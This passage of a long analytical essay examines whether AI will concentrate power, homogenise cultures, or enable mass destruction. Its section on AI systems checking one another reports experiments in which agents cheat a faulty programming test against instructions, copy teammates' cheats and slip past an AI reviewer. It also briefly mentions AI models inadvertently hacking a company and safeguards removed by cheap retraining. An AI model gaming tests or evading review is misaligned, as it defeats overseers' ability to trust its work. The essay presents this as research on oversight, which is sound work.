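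Redistribution could reach people who own nothing, as long as voters can still make governments pay. Voters would probably find this easier to arrange before AI replaces their work, while employers and governments still need them. A small share of the economy could be enough. If output rose a thousandfold and people received only 1% of it, they would have ten times today's total income. But they might struggle to defend that 1% if companies and machines held the other 99%. A constitution or treaty could protect people's share by reserving some land and energy for them and forbidding anyone to buy or seize those resources.

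Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own, as well as AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a law costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that adopts such laws alone may fall behind others.

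Some critics think people will keep more leverage than this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If governments still need human officials, those officials can object to or refuse orders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people also act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear for a bank withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the approach of superintelligence could set off a "social singularity", an abrupt social upheaval before the technology arrives.

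There are early signs of such a reaction. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but the opposition could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to resist, but argue that competition and lobbying would gradually weaken the resistance. A conflict might end in strong laws, or in a government using its AI to suppress the protesters.

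### Would AI systems check one another?

Laws that bind AI agents would need inspectors, and people could not examine millions of fast decisions. They might instead have AI systems monitor one another. Having many systems seems helpful here because a fault in one need not be shared by the rest, but this works only if the systems fail independently.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

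When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all three would cheat in about one case in 2,900. That would rise to about one in 16 if the first agent had a 7% chance of cheating, its cheat always passed, and each of the others then had a 94% chance of following.

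Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always labelled as rejected, 59 cheated too. The agents may partly have been copying a method that worked, since no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents within three rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

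Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so no developer's models are consistently the most honest.

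A thousand copies of one model that all read the same record may therefore provide little more protection than a single copy. Models from different developers, some of which only review the others' work, would probably be a better safeguard. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat, so it is uncertain whether agents running companies would also copy one another's tax evasion or bribery. If they did, once one company's AI had broken a law with impunity, the rest might soon break it too.

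### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give up their say willingly, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, arguing that once a machine is demonstrably safer than a person, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

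Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. According to Castro, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, in which they talk about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

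Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, and he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. If the handover looks inevitable because of competition, an agreement among the competitors could change that.

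Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single task, since the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, many sensible decisions to delegate a task could add up to a government by AI that nobody chose. An AI might draft a national budget, forecast its effects and advise the legislators who vote on it, leaving them with little to decide. Whether people could take a task back may matter more than whether AI performs it. A city could go back from self-driving cars to human drivers within a few years, but it would have much more trouble returning to human judges and officials if nobody had trained for those jobs in a generation.

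## Does widely used AI make cultures more alike?

AI could make cultures more alike even if people keep control of their governments and companies and no ruler imposes a single culture. This could happen in three ways. Billions of people might rely on a few models that give similar answers. Developers might train models to please the average person, which would remove minority views before anyone uses the models. Or one culture might win people over through persuasion or prestige, because AI works best in its language and treats its habits as normal.

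There is good evidence that AI models resemble one another and that text written with their help is more uniform, but much less evidence of lasting change in people.

### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They put 100 of these to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They then compared the answers using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with scores close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same request were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for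 word.

These scores exaggerate the sameness, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The researchers picked out pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs in the original study. The models do repeat themselves, but a high score often means only that two answers are about the same thing.

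In the original data, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river. This does not by itself show a lack of imagination, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and neither study measured how often they do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

They also found that some of the repetition is easy to reduce. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. This helps only if users ask for variety or companies build the instruction into their products.

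### Does the sameness spread to people?

Similar answers matter less if people rewrite or ignore them. In three experiments with 2,200 college admissions essays, Moon and colleagues found that human essays widened the range of ideas in a collection two to eight times as much as GPT-4 essays did. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) summarises this work and an experiment by Padmakumar and He that is closer to ordinary use, in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained on human feedback produced less varied content than people who wrote alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for brainstorming, where ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the ideas were more alike across users. All these experiments used older models, and they do not show how people who write with AI would write or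 think without it.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 entries to contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, after a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

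The entries also became more alike in their variable names and in how they loaded and plotted data. However, Burtch found no clear narrowing over time in contestants' approaches to the problems, and their choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge. He attributes this to programmers telling the AI which method they want and leaving the details to it, so that only the decisions they delegate converge. Kaggle rewards people for doing something different, so approaches might converge more in an ordinary office. They might also converge once people trust AI to choose the method, as many already do when they want a bug fixed and don't care how.

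A culture can lose distinctiveness through details too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indians and Americans wrote about their own cultural practices and values, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of researchers' native languages have weakened in papers published since language models became common. When the researchers had a model rewrite whole abstracts, the traces weakened further, though few scientists use AI so indiscriminately. Both studies fit the route through prestige, since the shared style belongs to a particular culture.

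Values are harder to measure than style. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to obligations to other people. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. It had almost vanished by the next task, which everyone did without AI.

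The participants' values did not become detectably more alike, because people with different starting points all moved the same way. But all three companies' models moved them in that direction, so switching suppliers would have done little to prevent the shift. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns of such a push towards individualism in societies that put more weight on family and community. The experiment included only Americans, so it cannot show whether this happens in those societies. Effects can last longer when a chatbot is trying to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute conversations with such a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for two weeks.

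No experiment has followed people through years of daily use, but a simple calculation shows what small effects could add up to. Suppose a regional style of writing starts at a distance D from the style of an AI that everyone uses. Each year, writers move a fraction a of the remaining distance towards the AI, while family, school and local books draw them a fraction b of the way back to the regional style. The distance d stops changing when the two movements cancel out:

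a × d = b × (D − d), so d = D × b / (a + b).

If both influences are equally strong, half the difference survives. But the next generation will learn from parents and teachers who have already changed. If each generation loses half of the difference it inherits, an eighth is left after three generations. An AI that adapted to each writer would not pull them all towards the same point. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) likewise finds that the outcome depends on whether people share one AI or have personalised ones, and on whether the AI learns from what they write with it.

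### Training towards the average

Developers usually train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that get high ratings. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the more popular answer does not reflect the minority's preference.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to survey questions, before and after such training, with those of people in several countries. On its measure of distance, 0 means that the model chooses each answer as often as the population does. After training, Google's Gemma was 0.52 from Americans, up from 0.36, and 0.51 from Japanese people, up from 0.33. The two populations were only 0.26 apart, so the trained model was about twice as far from either as they were from each other. Almost all the other models also moved away from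 the human answers. Trained models tend to concentrate on a few answers, whereas people in real populations disagree. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the figures for current ones may differ.

The AI systems that developers use to rate answers have a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of many answers and found that AI raters matched human opinion least well where people disagreed with each other. Using such raters in training could reward one acceptable answer over others that people like just as much.

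### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues proposed three goals to replace the average. Suppose someone asks whether grown children should take in an ageing parent, and 60% of the country would say yes, 30% that it depends and 10% no.

A model with *Overton pluralism* presents all three answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. To build such a model, developers could survey people, group their answers, ask a second sample which ones are reasonable, and train the model to cover every answer that enough people accept. Somebody has to set that threshold. If it is too low, the model treats weak views as equal to strong ones, and if it is too high, it leaves out minority views again.

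*Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked, so a Confucian family and a libertarian one can each get advice that fits their beliefs. The developer still decides which perspectives to allow, and the model may caricature them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives a reason to expect caricature. A model can also reach the right decision for reasons its users would reject. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models that predicted an organisation's decisions about equally accurately could differ greatly in how well they followed its way of deciding.

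With *distributional pluralism*, a model asked the question many times answers yes 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a population, but a person who asks once gets a single answer at random. Developers must also choose which population the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they always state whose judgements a model should match, because a model that matches a whole country may still misrepresent a region or a religious minority within it.

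### Constitutions and models that communities write

Communities could also decide for themselves how AI should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a representative sample of about a thousand people to draft principles on an online platform, then trained a model on those principles. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), the model showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with them, but it rejected some requests, including one for customised political content.

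These projects show that the public can write usable rules for AI. They are weaker evidence that communities can remain different, because under a national constitution everyone still gets the same model. The company also decides whether to adopt the constitution.

A modular design lets a community maintain its own part of an AI system. In Modular Pluralism (Feng and colleagues, 2024), a large general model works with several small ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. To give an Overton answer, each small model comments on the question and another model combines the comments. To give a steered answer, the system can rely on one community's model. A new community can add its own model without retraining the large one, which would be far more expensive. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present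 several perspectives. This is simpler, but it gives communities no separate part to maintain.

Laukkonen and colleagues extend the modular idea to the whole AI industry. In what they call a centralised design, whoever trains the model builds in one set of values, and users can adjust only what the trainer leaves open. China's design is openly centralised because its law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In a polycentric design, several developers with different outlooks train the underlying models, and many organisations adapt them. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for example, and an online forum might set rules for the AI agents that take part in it. Members who disliked their group's rules could copy them, change them and leave. Open-weight models make this easier because nobody needs the developer's permission to adapt them.

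Hardly anyone has tried such arrangements on a large scale, and Burtch's findings suggest a limit to what they could achieve. A community can write down its views on marriage or free speech, but it will not think to specify everything, and the underlying model's defaults will apply to whatever it leaves out. A thousand communities with different constitutions might still tell stories, plan meals and console the bereaved in much the same way. Real differences between underlying models may therefore matter more than having many packages built on one model.

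### Who decides what to measure?

Collecting many people's preferences can also impose a single way of describing the world. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls this "ontological flattening". It happens when developers turn something whose meaning people dispute into a fixed category that those people have no way to challenge.

One of his examples is a project to make AI-generated pictures of public spaces more inclusive. Thirty community organisations took part over two years. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to turn these into a training signal. In later tests, people preferred the retrained model's images more often than the original's, though they often had no preference.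 Neutral answers might have meant that a square feels safe to some people and threatening to others, or safe only by day, but training that needs a winner for every pair cannot use that information.

Mushkani accepts that every computer system has to simplify. He asks for "procedural pluralism", in which the people affected have a choice of outputs and also have authority over the categories, which they can reopen later. His example is weaker than his general point, because the participants helped choose the six criteria and the images improved by the participants' own standards. The objection is more serious for people who had no part in the workshops. If another city adopted the model, its residents would inherit six criteria they had never discussed.

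### Alone with a machine

Perfect personalisation would solve the problem of averaging, but it might dissolve the communities that pluralists want to protect. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes a possible future of "atomisation", in which each person and their AI form a separate bubble with its own standards of truth. There would then be as many outlooks as people, but a religion or a language needs other people who share it.

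They consider two alternatives. In one, small groups form around imaginative worlds that their members build together, but none of these worlds has much influence on wider society. Such groups used to need months or years of practice to make their beliefs feel real. AI can speed this up by playing the other side of the conversation at any hour, with no priest or friend there to urge caution. In the other, more hopeful alternative, law and other institutions adapt until people again have common standards, or at least a common way of mapping their disagreements.

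The evidence for atomisation consists mainly of psychiatric case reports and posts in online communities, and the psychiatrists who co-wrote the paper do not claim to know how common it is. But isolation doesn't guarantee variety. In those communities, people who had talked privately with chatbots about consciousness came away with strikingly similar ideas about awakening, recursion and hidden patterns, and the spiral became their shared symbol. Models tend to drift towards such themes, even when two of them converse without a person. A world of isolated individuals could therefore also be a monoculture if most of their conversations were with similar models.

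### Living with disagreement

The methods described so far try to represent disagreement inside AI. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think much work on AI alignment assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the belief that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. They reject the axiom because many disagreements persist despite education and debate. Societies hold together anyway, they argue, through courts, conventions and habits of compromise. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a huge quilt out of different patches.

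They recommend that AI systems know the setting they are working in, that communities be able to adapt them, that the systems keep learning as customs change, and that many overlapping bodies share authority over them. They also argue, on practical grounds, against a single assistant for everyone. If the same AI has to serve as a comedy writer and a technical support agent without knowing which job it is doing, its developer will make it bland enough for technical support. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the AI would still lack information about where it is being used.

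Critics might call this relativism. Leibo and colleagues reply that customs vary, but people can study rigorously which ways of handling conflict work. The reply is convincing about politics. Even if there is one true morality, people who have not yet agreed on it need some way to live together, and a developer who builds the supposed truth into AI too early may provoke the conflict that alignment was meant to prevent. But Leibo and colleagues also deny that factual questions must lead to agreement. Their case for courts and compromise doesn't need this claim, which would make it harder to say why a community should give up a false theory of cholera.

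Managing disagreement also takes power. They acknowledge that coercion sometimes holds the patches together, as when the US government forced southern states to desegregate their schools. But they think the main danger is that one group or AI becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else, and they hope overlapping authorities will prevent this. If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, those authorities would have no means of enforcing their decisions.

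The evidence that disagreement lasts comes from a world in which people learned mostly from other people. Even if debate never leads everyone to agree, people could still become more alike by delegating decisions to AI for convenience. Courts and legislatures would be little help against this, since they act when somebody complains, and a writer who accepts a suggested phrase has nothing to complain about.

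## Can power be widely spread without letting a few destroy everything?

A world with many powers and cultures could still end badly if a few members could destroy the rest. People can tolerate neighbours whose customs they dislike, but hardly neighbours who might release a plague. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the strongest safety argument for central control. It argues that if people discover a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction, today's governments will not be able to stop every group that wants to use it.

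### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have kept quiet, but other physicists would have discovered the secret too. Warning them would have spread it further, and a ban on physics would have made people wonder why. No government could have confiscated all the glass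 and metal. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would do this even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". They resemble the destroyers in Forethought's model of power-holders.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent even crimes that more than 99% of people abhor, nobody can reliably make states cooperate on vital matters, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or as a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open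 whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
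| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Scientists do overlook such dangers. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not react.

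Concentrating power doesn't remove every vulnerability. Easy mass destruction is the only one that comes from too many people having a dangerous capability. Two superpowers are enough for a first-strike crisis, and one laboratory is enough for an accident.

Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks stopping technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though societies can delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives could help when the danger comes from a few states, but it would do little about lone attackers. For example, suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents devastation only if the number needed is above 5,000, which has a probability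 of log₁₀ 2 / 4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom's rough estimate is 5–10%.

That leaves policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to restrain any state. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious, who can then send a drone or the police. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter someone preparing a pandemic.

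Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of black ball exists, so he is describing a scenario rather than making a recommendation. Critics often overlook this condition, as a commenter on the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out. But waiting for proof that such a black ball exists could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it on standby, although Bostrom admits that this would make oppression more likely.

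### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people or groups could each cause a disaster, and that each does so in a given year with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of a year without disaster is

(1 − r)^N.

Over several years, the exponent is N times the number of years. The table shows the result if r is one in a million.

| Actors able to cause a disaster | Chance of no disaster in one year | Chance of no disaster in ten years |
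|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.005% |

N is the number of people who can make the weapon, regardless of how many communities there are or how many people have political power. A single empire where every student can make the weapon therefore adds far more to N than a thousand self-governing communities where nobody can.

Monitoring and defence both reduce the risk from each actor. If the police intercept a proportion c of attempts, and defences such as vaccines defeat a proportion b of the rest, the chance of a safe year becomes

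(1 − r(1 − c)(1 − b))^N.

When c and b are both 90%, a million actors have a 99% chance of a safe year instead of 37%. Neither measure has to be perfect, and better defence can make up for less monitoring. But the same figures give only a 37% chance of a safe century. These chances may also be too high, because attackers clever enough to evade the police are probably better than average at getting past the defences.

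Actors are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the chance of a safe year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a weapon cannot work, and a 50% chance that it works and the yearly risk per actor is two in a million. The average risk per actor is still one in a million, but the chance of a safe year with a million actors rises from 37% to 57%. It never falls below 50%, however many actors there are, because the weapon may be impossible. Imitation can lower the chance. If one notorious attack made everybody ten times as likely to try, the chance of a safe year would drop from 37% to about one in 22,000.

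Defences can also fail together. Suppose everyone relies on one filter that stops 99% of attempts, but each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds a flaw and disables it everywhere. The chance of a safe year then falls from 99% to 93%. Communities with different defences would be less likely to lose them all at once.

### Defence without a ruler

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", is meant to provide the defences without the freedom tags. Buterin proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) because he feared that AI would remove the old limits on a ruler's reach. Opponents of past regimes could hide in distant places that officials had no time to watch. If AI did the watching, he feared, a board of five people might control a whole country, and a totalitarian regime might last for ever.

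Buterin argues that small communities do best where defence is easy. He partly credits mountains for the survival of Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons. Mountains also protected the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia. Where attack is easy, a small community needs a powerful protector, who may then become its ruler.

Technology could give defenders an advantage, as mountains do. For physical defence, Buterin recommends infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as local energy and satellite internet. For biological defence, he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people can check and manufacture locally. He divides digital defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber-defence deals with clear cases, such as theft from a digital wallet. Its tools include secure chips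 and zero-knowledge proofs, which can let someone prove, for example, that they are a citizen without revealing which one. Information defence deals with disputed cases, such as misleading claims. His favourite example is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes how this might work in a 2042 pandemic. Filters have already slowed the virus, pocket devices detect it in the air, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when the devices prompt them. The outbreak ends within two months, and nobody has to be forced to do anything. Epidemics suit this approach because, unlike nuclear explosions, they die out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and 60% of people avoid passing the virus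 on, the average falls to 0.8, even though the remaining 40% do nothing.

Critics concerned about AI safety told Buterin that these defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence could be only a few years away. He offered two fallbacks. The first is legal liability for the users of AI and the companies that develop or offer it. He would consider extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no government could exempt its own army.

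This would be a narrow form of central control. No one could use it to favour one side, but any one of the three bodies could stop the world's largest AI systems by withholding its signature, since all three are required. Buterin calls both fallbacks stopgaps because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

Buterin and Bostrom both want protective technology to arrive before the weapons it protects against. They differ over what to do if it never arrives. Bostrom thinks some weapons might keep their advantage over defences even when technology is fully developed, and Buterin's d/acc offers no lasting defence against such weapons.

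### Fire codes and surveillance

In *Which Future?*, physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is. In 1960 only the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, and doing so took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks much smaller groups could now plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction.

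Nielsen doubts that building safe AI models will solve this. A model that understands how a virus evades the immune system can help design a gene therapy or a weapon, and somebody will always have a reason to build a version without safeguards. He compares the problem to fire. People make buildings hard to burn and install alarms, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn houses down, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Companies will pay for some of the equivalent protection against AI, as airlines pay to prevent crashes, but they have less reason to prevent harm that appears late or falls on everyone.

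Nielsen also observes that protection against fire, disease and nuclear weapons has nearly always involved surveillance, which gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He hopes technical design can limit this power. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the customer's research, by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. But he says nobody yet knows a general way to build surveillance that improves safety without risking authoritarianism.

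In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is more suspicious of the safety argument itself. He points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was pursuing real terrorists before Edward Snowden's revelations, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He wants societies to judge risks and safeguards by evidence, and to let no government, company or AI have a monopoly on intelligence. He also doubts that a centralised system would ever lead to a decentralised one.

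However, Barak's examples involve threats, such as spies, that could not have ended civilisation. If one attack could kill a billion people, evidence about the size of the risk might arrive too late to help. His examples are a good reason to distrust officials who announce such a threat, but they don't show that the threat is false.

### Attack and defence in 2026

In biology, there is better evidence that safeguards are weak than about whether attackers or defenders would win if the safeguards failed. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, and the model performs very badly at producing human viruses. But they released the model and its training code, and warned that further training might undo the protection. In an earlier experiment by a group that included the biologist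 Kevin Esvelt, retraining an open language model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Making a working weapon still takes much more than helpful text, and Nielsen found that experts disagree sharply about how soon AI will be able to design viruses. Defence may be slow in any case, since filters would have to be installed in millions of buildings.

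Software is different because a repair can reach millions of machines in a day. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the month before. The companies also wrote that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some of the signatories sell such tools, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a public agency, is worried too. Its *Cyber chief* expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of cheap technology for leaving organisations exposed.

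So the outcome may depend on who gets the best models first and how quickly they act. Open models have recently been six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A bank with a large security team might find and repair most of its weaknesses in that time. A small hospital probably could not, unless it moved its records to a big cloud company, which would make it safer but more dependent. Unlike mountainous terrain, this kind of defence doesn't favour small communities.

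### The secret weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and do not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

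The British government learned of the discovery through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not identify the algorithms. For a while, two companies and at least two governments knew of flaws in security that much of the world relied on. There is no sign that any of them exploited the flaws, but outsiders had no way to check. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that rumours spread in the absence of public details, and some people feared that banks and much of the internet would become vulnerable within days.

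Keeping the method of attack secret gave defenders time. Publishing it before most organisations could replace their cryptography might have taught it to every capable criminal. Anthropic had been more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. It told the scheme's designers in June 2026 and later published the details. Openness was easier in that case because HAWK was only a candidate, so few people depended on it.

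But two companies found the new weaknesses independently, so a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. She supports caution about publishing them but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries would continue theirs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Bostrom, who has no such interest, makes the same point about Szilard's secret. The two companies have given themselves about seven months to replace their cryptography, roughly as long as open models have recently taken to catch up in cybersecurity. Many smaller organisations will need longer.

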